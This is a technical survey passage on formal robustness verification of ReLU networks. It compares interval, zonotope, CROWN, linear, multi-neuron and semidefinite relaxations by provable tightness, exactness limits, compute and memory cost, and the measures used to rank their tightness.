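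A full SDP requires the entire table to be positive semidefinite, which implies the condition on every 2 × 2 block. The converse fails. A 3 × 3 table with 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 everywhere else passes every 2 × 2 test, since 0.81 is less than 1, but its entries sum to −2.4, which a positive semidefinite table doesn't allow. This gives the chain

true margin ≥ SDP bound ≥ SOCP bound ≥ linear program bound.

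On the same images, the certified accuracies of the three methods follow the same order.

The chain holds only if all three programs use the same variable bounds and include the linear program's constraints. Maleki and colleagues say that it doesn't rank implementations with different preprocessing or numerical settings. For example, an SOCP built on interval bounds isn't guaranteed to be tighter than a linear program built on α-CROWN bounds.

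The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues leaves out the triangle's upper line, so it falls outside the chain. For a neuron whose input is a network input, the SDP's upper curve matches that line when l = −u and lies above it between l and u in every other unstable case.

Take one input x between −1 and 2 and the output max(x, 0) − 2x/3. The true maximum is 2/3, which the output reaches at both ends of the interval. The triangle's upper line is 2(x + 1)/3, so the linear program also gives exactly 2/3. The SDP allows

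−x/6 + √(x + 2)/2,

which peaks at x = 0.25 with a value of 0.708. The original paper's claim to be tighter than previous relaxations therefore can't hold for every network. Salman and colleagues made the same point, naming layers with a single neuron as a case where the linear program can win. Adding the triangle's line to the SDP removes the problem.

The proved orderings are as follows.

| Never looser | Than | Conditions |
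|---|---|---|
| Linear program that recomputes every intermediate bound | Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately from its own input, including intervals and jointly tuned α-CROWN | Solver reaches the optimum |
| Linear program with given intermediate bounds | Zonotope, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, Wong–Kolter | Same intermediate bounds |
| α-CROWN with the best slopes | CROWN and zonotope (it equals the linear program) | Same intermediate bounds |
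| CROWN with every lower slope set to 0 | Interval bound propagation | Each method computes its own intermediate bounds |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | Linear program | Same intermediate bounds, triangles kept |
| Second-order cone program | Linear program | Same variable bounds, triangles kept |
| Semidefinite program | Second-order cone program | Same variable bounds and linear constraints |

### Pairs with no fixed order

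Networks with a single ReLU are enough to show that the remaining pairs have no fixed order. The first three rows below use one input x between −1 and 2. The last row uses the network x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. "k-ReLU" is the multi-neuron relaxation of Singh, Ganvir and colleagues. It groups unstable neurons, so with only one unstable neuron it reduces to the triangle relaxation.

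| Bound sought | True value | Interval | Zonotope | CROWN | Triangle and k-ReLU | SDP without triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, max(x, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower, max(x, 0) − 0.9x | 0 | −1.8 | −0.47 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper, max(x, 0) − 2x/3 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Upper, max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.21 |

For the output max(x, 0), only the sign matters, so intervals are exact, while the zonotope is looser because it allows negative outputs. Subtracting 0.9x makes the output's dependence on x matter much more, and the interval bound drops to −1.8.

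The same two rows separate intervals from CROWN, whose lower slope of 1 on this range gives r ≥ x but loses r ≥ 0. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe DeepPoly with every lower slope set to 0 as strictly more precise than intervals. Its constraints on an unstable neuron imply the interval bounds 0 ≤ r ≤ u and also keep the upper line's link to z. By induction over the layers, its bounds are always at least as tight as interval bounds. The adaptive rule usually chosen for CROWN reduces the relaxation's area but loses this guarantee.

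Zonotopes and CROWN differ only in the lower line, which here is 2x/3 for the zonotope and x for CROWN. The zonotope's line is higher when x is negative, and CROWN's is higher when x is positive. Which method gives the better bound therefore depends on which inputs bring the output close to its minimum, and those inputs change with the output's other terms. In a deeper network, the difference also affects the next layer's intermediate bounds.

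The SDP and multi-neuron relaxations each win one of the last two rows. In the third row, the missing triangle line costs the SDP 0.04. In the fourth, k-ReLU has no second neuron to group, but the SDP can use its limits on the inputs' second moments. In the notation of averages, an input between 0 and 1 satisfies E[x²] ≤ E[x]. If both inputs have mean m, the difference x₁ − x₂ has mean 0 and a second moment of at most 4(m − m²), so the SDP bound on the output is

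m + √(m − m²).

This peaks at ½ + √½ ≈ 1.21, and unequal means give nothing higher. But the result depends on which multi-neuron relaxation is used. Mao and colleagues consider a stronger one that computes the convex hull of the ReLU's output together with all the inputs to its layer. For this network it adds r ≤ 1 − x₂, so the output x₂ + r is at most 1, the exact value.

When two methods have no fixed order, a verifier can run both and keep the higher lower bound, since both are sound. It can also keep the tighter of the two values for every intermediate bound. The combined method is then never looser than either method alone, provided that narrower intermediate bounds can't loosen either one. The triangle program meets this condition. CROWN's default rule may not, because a change in l or u can switch its lower slope from 0 to 1.

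### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

How loose a bound is depends on both the function and the network that computes it, so two networks with identical outputs on every input can get different bounds. ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise linear functions. Baader and colleagues therefore ask which of these functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly, meaning that the relaxation returns the true minimum and maximum over every input box.

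The function |x| has range [0, 1] for x between −1 and 1. It can be written as the network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) or as −x + 2 max(x, 0). Interval bounds give [0, 2] for the first network and [−1, 3] for the second. CROWN with all lower slopes at 0 gives the exact range for the first but [−1, 1] for the second. The triangle relaxation is exact on both.

Interval arithmetic can be exact for any monotone function of one input. The construction sums ramps of the form β − max(β − s max(x − x₀, 0), 0), which rise from 0 to β and then stay flat. The input appears only once in each ramp, so interval arithmetic loses no dependence within it. No network for |x| has exact interval bounds, nor does any network for another one-input function that changes direction. For every continuous function, some network has interval bounds within any chosen tolerance, but the required network width grows without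 limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

The triangle relaxation and CROWN with a fixed slope of 0 or 1 can also be exact for every convex function of one input, but the triangle is far less sensitive to how the network computes the function. A convex function with ten bends can be written as a linear term plus ten ReLUs, each of which can face left or right, making 1,024 networks. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle is exact on all of them. CROWN with all slopes at 0 gives exact bounds on just one of them, and that network needs an eleventh ReLU when the function has no flat section. Baader and colleagues leave open whether either relaxation can be exact for every function of one input. Multi-neuron relaxations can be, using networks with a single hidden layer.

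Functions of several inputs are much harder to bound exactly. No finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds, even though the function is monotone and its exact range over a box can therefore be computed from its values at two corners. The same result holds for every relaxation that bounds each ReLU separately, using only that ReLU's input, since none of them is tighter than the triangle.

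Multi-neuron relaxations do not share this limit, but they have one of their own. Mao and colleagues study the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which computes the convex hull of each layer's possible inputs and outputs, with no cap on the group size. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with outputs

u₁ = max(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0), u₂ = max(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0).

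The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give u = (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the function is 0. No input produces (1, 1), but the layer-wise relaxation must include it, so its lower bound is at most 0.

Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as desired. Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem if the relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, because inserting enough layers that only pass values along separates the two halves of the example again. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. Every such relaxation is therefore loose on some network, though it may not be loose on a particular network of interest.

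They also prove that there are two ways around this limit. For any network and any convex polytope of inputs, there is another network with the same outputs on that polytope for which the tightest layer-wise relaxation computes exact bounds. The construction adds polynomially many neurons to the hidden layers to copy the input forward, so that the last layer keeps enough information about it. But computing the convex hull for the wider layers may be intractable, so the theorem doesn't supply a practical verifier. For the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, a much weaker relaxation is enough. Taking the maximum of two values at a time gives a network in which each step has one unstable ReLU, and the hull of that ReLU with its layer's inputs is exact at every step.

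The other way is to split the input set. The layer-wise relaxation is exact on each piece if the piece remains a convex polytope after every layer, and can be inexact otherwise. Intervals gain much less from splitting. For x₁ + max(x₂ − x₁, 0) on the box [p, 1] × [q, 1], they give an upper bound of 2 − p, but the true maximum is 1. Any finite partition into boxes includes such a piece with p < 1, so the bound never becomes exact.

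Mao and colleagues also compare how many cases branch and bound may need with single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations. They prove that multi-neuron relaxations need at most as many cases as there are activation patterns (records of which ReLUs are on and off) over the input set, and that single-neuron relaxations need at least that many. The single-neuron limit makes sense only as a worst case, since the triangle bounds max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) exactly without splitting. The comparison counts cases, not running time, and each case takes longer with a multi-neuron relaxation.

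### Exact semidefinite bounds for one hidden layer

An SDP is exact when its optimal table of products comes from a single real input rather than from a mixture of values that satisfies the ReLU equation only on average. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) gives conditions for exactness. (This Zhang is not the first author of CROWN.) The paper considers the problem of finding the smallest change to an input, measured by Euclidean distance, that brings the hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

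For a single neuron, Zhang's theorem gives the exact range of ρ for which the SDP relaxation is loose. If the target output is 1 and the starting input is −1, that range is 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1, and the relaxation is exact for every other positive ρ. For one hidden layer, the relaxation is guaranteed to be exact if ρ is small compared with the smallest entry of the target and the starting point isn't too far from the target. The threshold for ρ also depends on the inverse of WWᵀ, which exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs.

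These guarantees don't carry over to the usual margin problem, where an attacker needs only to push the output across a boundary, not into a small ball. Zhang obtains that problem by letting ρ and the target grow without limit together, and as they grow, the condition on ρ stops holding. This is consistent with the small network, where the SDP gave 2.76 for a true maximum of 2.4 even though there was only one hidden layer. With several hidden layers, Zhang finds that the relaxation is usually loose, except in the trivial case where the starting input already meets the target.

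In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) use a sum-of-squares (SOS) relaxation to bound the maximum of a linear function of the output over a box. To prove that this function never exceeds γ, they write γ minus the function as a sum of squared polynomials, plus further sums of squares multiplied by the problem's constraints. They find the polynomials by solving an SDP. At order 2 these expressions can have degree up to 4, which allows more proofs than Raghunathan and colleagues' program but makes the SDP larger.

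Their earlier work had proved semidefinite relaxations exact for a single neuron, for inputs in an ellipsoid, and for a box with a diagonal weight matrix, where no two neurons share an input. The 2026 theorem allows each unstable neuron to share inputs with at most one other. Each such pair must also depend on its shared inputs through a single common quantity, and each neuron's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever value the shared ones take. For example, the pair

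z₁ = 2a + s, z₂ = 2b + s, with a, b and s between −1 and 1,

meets both requirements. Under these conditions, and a further one on the function being maximised, the order-2 relaxation is exact.

Few trained networks would qualify. The small network fails because its two neurons depend on separate quantities, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In a fully connected image classifier, nearly every first-layer neuron depends on nearly every pixel, so each unstable neuron shares inputs with almost all the others.

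## What each method costs in time and memory

The families of verifiers differ by many orders of magnitude in the time and memory they need. Both depend mainly on the number of hidden layers L, their width w, the number of inputs d and the number of margins m to bound.

### Counting the work for one network

The counts below are for a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs (one per pixel), six hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and ten classes, which leaves nine margins to bound. With the margins as its outputs, the network has 358,600 weights, and one prediction takes that many multiplications. The counts assume dense matrices and the worst case, in which all 1,200 ReLUs are unstable.

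| Method | How the work grows | Work for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | dw + Lw² + mw | 2 forward passes, 0.72 million multiplications |
| Zonotope | Ldw² + L²w³ | 1 forward pass with up to 1,984 error terms, 280 million multiplications |
| CROWN with interval intermediate bounds | m(dw + Lw²) | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass, 3.9 million multiplications |
| CROWN | Ldw² + L²w³ + m(dw + Lw²) | 6 backward passes, 477 million multiplications |
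| α-CROWN, 20 gradient steps | steps × CROWN | 120 backward passes, 19 billion multiplications |
| Triangle linear program, inherited intermediate bounds | m programs | 9 programs |
| Triangle linear program, every intermediate bound solved | 2(L − 1)w + m programs | 2,009 programs |
| Multi-neuron relaxation, one group of three per neuron | number of groups × a cost exponential in group size | 1,200 convex hulls, then 9 programs |
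| Semidefinite relaxation | m matrices with 1 + d + Lw rows | 9 programs, 3.9 million matrix entries each |

Interval arithmetic needs two matrix products per layer, so it costs about as much as two predictions.

A zonotope needs a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per error term, and each affine step multiplies this matrix by W. The input contributes 784 terms and every unstable ReLU adds another, so the step into the second hidden layer takes 39 million multiplications and the step into the sixth takes 71 million. Li and colleagues say the running time of zonotopes is proportional to Lw³. This holds if the number of terms stays close to the width, but without merging, the terms accumulate with depth and the time grows with L²w³.

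In CROWN, each bound is one row of a matrix that the verifier multiplies backwards through the weights. A hidden layer of 200 neurons needs 400 rows because each neuron has a lower and an upper bound. The first hidden layer needs no backward pass, so layers two to six need 2,000 rows and the margins need nine. Zhang and colleagues derive the L²w³ growth from the fact that a backward pass for a full layer takes up to Lw³ time and each layer after the first needs its own pass. Li and colleagues give Lw³ for this family, which matches a single pass with the intermediate bounds already known.

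Almost all of CROWN's work in the example goes into intermediate bounds, and the nine margins take only 3.2 million multiplications. A few extra classes would therefore add little, although a thousand would add about 356 million. Input size matters more, because the last step of each pass, into the 784 pixels, accounts for two thirds of the total. For colour images with 3,072 input values, that step alone would take 1.2 billion multiplications.

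Each gradient step of α-CROWN repeats the CROWN computation and then differentiates it. Differentiating takes about as many multiplications as the computation itself, because each matrix product has a counterpart of the same size in the gradient calculation. A faster variant tunes only the slopes in the final pass and leaves the intermediate bounds fixed instead of tightening them. Twenty steps of this variant add about 130 million multiplications to CROWN's 477 million.

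### Linear programs, neuron groups and semidefinite matrices

The largest linear program for the example has 3,184 variables, 1,200 equations and 3,600 triangle inequalities. If the verifier solves for every intermediate bound, it needs 2,009 programs, the same as the number of rows in CROWN. At one second each, they would take about 33 minutes for one image. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise on GPUs, and that CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster.

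The programs for one layer don't depend on each other, so a cluster can solve them at the same time, but the next layer's programs need their results. Zhao and colleagues did this with mixed-integer programs on layers of 256 neurons, using 512 CPU threads, two per neuron. They limited each solve to 30 seconds, which capped the time at one minute per layer. They also stopped a solve as soon as it showed that the neuron was stable.

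The time and memory that multi-neuron relaxations need depend on the number and size of the groups. A layer of 200 unstable neurons contains 1.3 million possible groups of three and 2.5 billion groups of five, so a verifier can use only a small selection. For each group of three, PRIMA's construction needs 26 bounds on sums and differences of the group's inputs, and six of these are the ordinary intermediate bounds. With one group of three per neuron, the 1,000 groups in layers two to six would need up to 20,000 extra rows of back-substitution, ten times as many as CROWN uses in total. The same number of groups of five would need up to 232,000.

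The hull computation is an additional step that combines up to 8 pieces for a group of three neurons and 32 for a group of five. The linear programs also grow because they include every new inequality. Li and colleagues report that the complexity of this family ranges from Lw³ to exponential in the number of neurons, depending on how many constraints the user allows.

The matrix in the example's semidefinite relaxation has 1 + 784 + 1,200 = 1,985 rows and 3.9 million entries, about half of them distinct. The main difficulty is the linear system that an interior-point solver, the standard accurate kind, must solve at every iteration. The system has one unknown per constraint, so four constraints per ReLU and one per input give about 5,600 unknowns. Factorising it takes about 29 billion multiplications, more than all twenty steps of α-CROWN, and a solver typically needs a few dozen iterations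 for each of the nine margins.

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, timed the original formulation with the interior-point solver MOSEK on a 64-core CPU. The mean time per image was 6,717 seconds on a nine-layer network of width 100 and 48,817 seconds (more than 13 hours) on one of width 200, about seven times as long.

A first-order solver avoids the large linear system. It takes many steps, each built from matrix-vector products and quick to compute, so it needs much less memory. It also converges more slowly, and stopping it early gives a looser bound. One such solver, SDP-FO, still took about a thousand times as long as Wang and colleagues' method. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, put the practical limit of full semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons,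 whereas bound propagation reaches millions. They add that semidefinite programs are too computationally demanding to use for the intermediate bounds as well, which would take 2,000 more programs in the example. Boyer and colleagues took their intermediate bounds from α,β-CROWN.

### Memory on a GPU

In the example, the CROWN coefficients for one layer take little more than a megabyte. Convolutional networks can need far more memory because one layer can hold tens of thousands of neurons. A dense coefficient matrix between two layers of 32,768 neurons takes 4.3 gigabytes in single precision, and CROWN needs one for lower bounds and one for upper bounds.

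*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) estimates peak memory as (L + C)w² numbers, where L is the number of layers, w is their width, and C is the number of coefficient matrices the GPU must hold at once. In one of the paper's tests, the largest weight matrix took 4 gigabytes, but bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 gigabytes.

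Optimised slopes can take far more memory than either. Full α-CROWN can give every bound its own slope for every earlier ReLU. In the example, that makes 1.2 million slopes per image, over three times the number of weights. During branch and bound, each case in the batch also needs its own copy of the slopes it uses. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes, compared with 1.5 megabytes of weights. Peak memory rose from 212 megabytes with 512 cases in a batch to 1,537 megabytes with 4,096 cases.

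A verifier can split its work across several GPUs, but the way it does so may change the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin first split both the weights and the coefficient matrices across two GPUs, which halved peak memory. To limit communication, their code used interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds, and on a six-layer network the final bounds were looser by more than 700. Splitting only the weights left every bound bit-for-bit identical and saved 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks, but it saved nothing during branch and bound, when the slopes took up most of the memory.

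### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to reduce computation is to skip stable neurons, which need no relaxation. A verifier can run interval arithmetic first, then compute CROWN bounds only for the neurons that remain unstable. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on an NVIDIA A100 GPU in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. (This is not the Singh who developed DeepPoly.) On a 34-layer residual network with 968,000 neurons, the GPU verifier GPUPoly took 492 seconds per image for full DeepPoly and 0.41 seconds when it skipped stable neurons.

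That network was trained with DiffAI, a method that favours tight bounds, so interval bounds already showed whether most of its neurons were active or inactive. On an 18-layer network trained against adversarial attacks, the running time of the study's own tool, Scepter, fell only from 8.4 seconds to 5.0.

Using interval bounds for all the intermediate layers saves even more, because only one backward pass remains (the 3.9-million row in the first table). In Scepter, this takes barely longer than interval arithmetic, as these times in milliseconds per image show, but the relaxations start from much wider intervals.

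| Network | Neurons | Interval | CROWN with interval intermediate bounds | Zonotope (DeepZ) | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSuper | 88,544 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 67 | 39 |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 | 86 | 20,745 | 8,017 |
| ResNet50 | 2.9 million | 129 | 156 | did not finish | 189,889 |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 2,381 | 2,396 | did not finish | 908,540 |

DeepPoly finished on VGG-16 just within the 1,000-second limit. In the same tests, zonotopes were faster than DeepPoly on small networks but slower on large ones, probably because they carry forward an error term for every unstable ReLU in earlier layers.

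Merging error terms limits that growth. For each neuron, the verifier sums the absolute weights of the terms to be removed and replaces them with one new term specific to that neuron. At the sixth layer of the example, merging the 1,000 terms from earlier ReLUs into 200 would leave 984 terms instead of 1,784. The merged set contains the old one, so the bound stays sound, but merging discards the information those terms held about dependence between neurons.

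Convolutional layers let a verifier save memory without loosening its bounds. A neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, and the window grows as substitution moves backwards. GPUPoly stores coefficients only inside these windows. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPUPoly, reports that standard matrix libraries run out of memory at about 170,000 neurons, whereas GPUPoly handles about a million. (This Müller is not the first author of PRIMA.) The saving shrinks once substitution passes through a ReLU. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, but each ReLU has its own slope, so the verifier must store separate coefficients for every position, 1,024 times as many for a 32 × 32 feature map.

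Semidefinite programs are similarly sparse because each ReLU constraint links only adjacent layers. A solver can therefore replace the large matrix with one smaller matrix per pair of adjacent layers. In the example, six matrices with 1.8 million entries in total replace one with 3.9 million, and the largest has 985 rows instead of 1,985.

Boyer and colleagues also remove stable neurons. If 50 of every 200 neurons were unstable, a block linking two hidden layers would shrink from 401 rows to 101. Removing inactive neurons doesn't loosen the relaxation, but substituting an active neuron's formula creates products between distant layers, which the smaller matrices don't contain. The researchers bound those products linearly, which loosens the relaxation somewhat. They also put all rival classes into a single program, which keeps the running time nearly constant as the number of classes grows.

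Chiu and colleagues keep the semidefinite approach but replace its dense matrix condition with a stricter test that compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its row. For perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, their method took an average of 24.6 seconds per image on one colour-image classifier, compared with 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN.

### Timing methods fairly

Running times depend on the implementation as well as the method. Scepter computes the same DeepPoly bounds as its competitors, yet Singh and colleagues found it 5.7 times faster on average than auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN uses, and 31 times faster than Neuton, the general-purpose system Scepter builds on. On CPUs, it ran zonotope analysis 522 times faster than ERAN, an older tool. These differences can make a tighter method run faster than a looser one. On ResNet18, interval arithmetic in auto_LiRPA took 269 milliseconds,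 three times as long as the tighter CROWN variant with interval intermediate bounds in Scepter. A comparison of two relaxations should therefore run both in the same code base, or at least in equally optimised ones.

Differences in hardware also distort comparisons of running time. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took about 41 hours on a single CPU to verify one image on a DiffAI-trained ResNet18. Scepter took 8 seconds on an A100 for a network also called ResNet18, though with a much smaller perturbation. Zhao and colleagues compared bounds computed on one V100 GPU with their own, computed on 512 CPU threads. Their method spent 90 seconds per instance on intermediate bounds, or up to 13 hours of thread time. Multiplying each running time by the rental price of its hardware makes these results comparable.

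Batching matters because a GPU runs far below capacity when it processes one small network at a time. GPUPoly processes images singly while Scepter groups them, so time per image depends on how many images the user has. Batching can also hide a difference in workload. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's two-GPU code initially appeared to have a 27-fold advantage, but they found that the single-GPU version was automatically enlarging its batches and so handling different cases. When both versions processed the same 49,888 cases, peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one GPU and 1,541 on each of two.

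A report should give the fixed start-up time and the time per image separately, because loading a model, compiling it and launching a solver can all take longer than bounding a small network. Scepter, for example, generates specialised code once for each architecture, which saves time over thousands of images but may not for one. Licences also matter for linear and semidefinite programs. Gurobi and MOSEK are commercial solvers, and a licence that limits how many copies run at once would remove much of the benefit of solving hundreds of programs in parallel.

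It is often better to measure how long a verifier takes to reach a given bound, such as the zero that certifies an image, than how long it takes to finish. α-CROWN, for example, has a sound bound after every gradient step, so it can reach that bound before it finishes. A plot of bound against time shows how long a method takes to reach each threshold.

Zhao and colleagues computed intermediate bounds by several methods and passed them to the same mixed-integer solver. CROWN's bounds took 3.5 seconds to compute, and the solver then took 346 seconds. Their own method's bounds took 90 seconds, but the solver then took only 65. The solver settled more instances with the faster-computed bounds when time limits were short, and with the slower-computed ones when limits were longer.

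Average times can also leave out failed runs. Singh and colleagues compute each speed-up only over networks that both systems completed. Scepter's 22-fold speed-up over a tool called IVAN on DeepPoly therefore comes from 26 small networks, because IVAN completed none of the larger ones. Any report of average times should include the number of unfinished runs, the time limit and the available memory.

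## Choosing a measure of tightness

Tightness, unlike running time, has no natural unit. Researchers measure it in at least nine ways, and two measures can rank the same methods differently. Below, m* is the true minimum of one margin over the input box, and L is a verifier's lower bound on it, so L ≤ m*.

### Measures based on the bound

When methods are compared by the raw margin bound L on one margin of one network, the method with the higher L is tighter. Values of L are not comparable across networks, because class scores have an arbitrary scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten does not change any prediction, but it makes m*, L and the difference between any two methods' bounds ten times larger.

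The gap to the exact optimum, G = m* − L, measures how much the bound could still improve, but it depends on the same scale. Dividing by |m*| removes the scale but makes the gap very large when m* is close to 0, as it is for the inputs that are hardest to certify. For example, a bound of −0.09 on a true margin of 0.01 has a relative gap of 1,000%, compared with 10% for a bound of 9 on a true margin of 10.

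Some studies count how often the gap is practically zero. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tighten the SDP by requiring every entry in its table of products to be nonnegative. They treat a bound as tight when it lies within 10⁻⁴ of the optimum from a mixed-integer program. Their test networks all have random weights between −1 and 1, so this tolerance is roughly comparable across them. The same tolerance would be far stricter on classifiers with scores in the hundreds.

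The share of the gap closed compares a method with a baseline whose bound is L₀:

S = (L − L₀)/(m* − L₀).

For an upper bound, the signs flip. The two-neuron network bounded earlier has a true maximum of 2.4, and the methods gave upper bounds of 4.4, 3.3, 2.76 and 2.4. The table shows the resulting lower bounds on three possible margins, 5 − y, 3.5 − y and 2.5 − y. A positive entry certifies the input. The zonotope, CROWN and α-CROWN give the same values here as the triangle program.

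| Method | Upper bound on y | 5 − y | 3.5 − y | 2.5 − y | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 4.4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0% |
| Triangle linear program | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 55% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.76 | 2.24 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 82% |
| Joint relaxation | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

With a threshold of 5, every method certifies the input, so a study that counts verdicts would report a tie. With 3.5, only interval arithmetic fails. With 2.5, only the joint relaxation succeeds, and the SDP scores no better than interval arithmetic even though it closes 82% of the gap.

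The share closed depends on the baseline. With the triangle program's 3.3 as the baseline, the same SDP bound closes 60% of the gap instead of 82%, so two papers can report different percentages for identical bounds. The share is undefined when the baseline is exact, because the denominator is zero. This happens with interval arithmetic's lower bound of 0 on y. When the baseline is nearly exact, small changes in the bound being measured cause large changes in the share.

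The ratio of bound widths compares the whole computed output range with the true one:

W = (U − L)/(U* − L*),

where U is the upper bound and the stars mark the true extremes. A value of 1 is exact. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, use this ratio for regression networks and add up the widths when there are several outputs. The scale cancels, so ratios from different networks are comparable.

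Width is a suitable measure for a controller whose output has to stay between two limits. A robustness proof needs only one bound, but the other bound can determine how verifiers rank by width. On the two-neuron network, W is 1.83 for interval arithmetic, 1.74 for the zonotope, 1.38 for the triangle program and 2.04 for CROWN with its default slopes. CROWN ranks last because its lower bound is loose, although its upper bound is tighter than the interval one by 1.1.

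A one-sided ratio avoids this problem. Let m₀ be the margin at the unperturbed input. Then

(m₀ − L)/(m₀ − m*)

is the drop in the margin that the verifier allows, divided by the largest drop that can really happen. For the upper bound on y, measured from its value of 0.4 at the centre of the square, the ratio is 2.0 for interval arithmetic, 1.45 for the triangle program, 1.18 for the SDP and 1 for the joint relaxation. It needs no baseline and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it does require m*.

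### Certified accuracy and certified radius

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is

CA(ε) = (number of correctly classified inputs with L > 0 for every rival)/(number of test inputs).

The fraction of properties verified is usually the figure a user wants, and it has the same meaning for every network. But it depends only on the sign of each bound, so it can't distinguish a bound that narrowly fails to prove a property from one that fails by a wide margin.

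The choice of ε can determine the result. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) certified a colour-image classifier with 65,000 neurons against perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images, a simple bound that multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch its input certified 47.5%, and their own method certified 63.5%. Because 2.5% is so near zero, it shows little about how far α-CROWN's bounds fell short. They also note that branch and bound works well with bounds like α-CROWN's when the perturbation is small but can fail completely when it is larger. At a smaller ε, the differences between the methods might have been modest.

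Certified accuracy is also coarse, since with 200 images each one accounts for half a percentage point. Two methods with equal accuracy may certify different images, so it helps to report how many only method A certifies and how many only method B certifies.

The largest certified radius is the largest ε at which L is still positive for every rival. It measures tightness in units of the input, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and it can separate methods whose verdicts at a fixed radius are the same. Suppose the inputs of the two-neuron network range over [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], and the margin is 2.5 − y. Once both neurons are unstable, the upper bounds on y are

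0.4 + 4ε for interval arithmetic,

0.3 + 3ε for the triangle program,

0.2 + ε + √((ε + 0.2)² + ε²) for the SDP,

0.4 + 2ε for the joint relaxation, which is exact.

Setting each expression equal to 2.5 gives largest certified radii of 0.53, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.05. These radii rank all four methods, whereas the verdicts at ε = 1 only separate the joint relaxation, which succeeds, from the other three.

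Finding the radius takes many runs per image, so researchers search more coarsely when a method is slow. Salman and colleagues searched for the Wong–Kolter radius to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, but stopped the search for their linear programs once the step fell below 5% of that radius. On one small convolutional network, the mean radius was 0.1532 for Wong–Kolter and 0.1608 for both linear programs, the one that inherits its intermediate bounds and the one that solves for all of them. The increase is 5%, or one search step, so the search was too coarse to show how large the gain was or whether the slower program improved on the faster one.

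A binary search also assumes the bound gets steadily worse as ε grows. CROWN's default rule can switch a slope in a deeper layer when the intermediate bounds change, so the bound may improve at a larger radius. Any radius the search returns is still sound, because a proof for a large box covers every smaller box inside it, but it may not be the largest radius the verifier can prove.

### Measures taken inside the network

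A neuron is unstable if its bounds satisfy l < 0 < u. Counting unstable neurons requires no reference value and helps predict how long an exact solver will take, but as a measure of tightness, the count reflects only the intermediate bounds. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are unstable under every method, although the upper bounds range from 2.4 to 4.4. The count also gives a neuron that ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 the same weight as one that ranges from −10 to 10, and it includes neurons that barely affect the margin.

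The area of a relaxation takes the widths into account. For a neuron with lower line h_L and upper line h_U it is

A = ∫ (h_U(z) − h_L(z)) dz, from z = l to z = u.

*DualApp* (2022) classes this as a neuron-wise measure and contrasts it with network-wise tightness, which compares the output ranges produced by all the relaxations together. The area rule gave CROWN the worst lower bound on the two-neuron network, and *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) states more generally that tightness at individual neurons is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for a tight result. Small areas still often help. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) explains this by proving that the tightest linear bounds for single neurons remain the tightest through one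 layer, though the guarantee doesn't extend to deeper networks in general.

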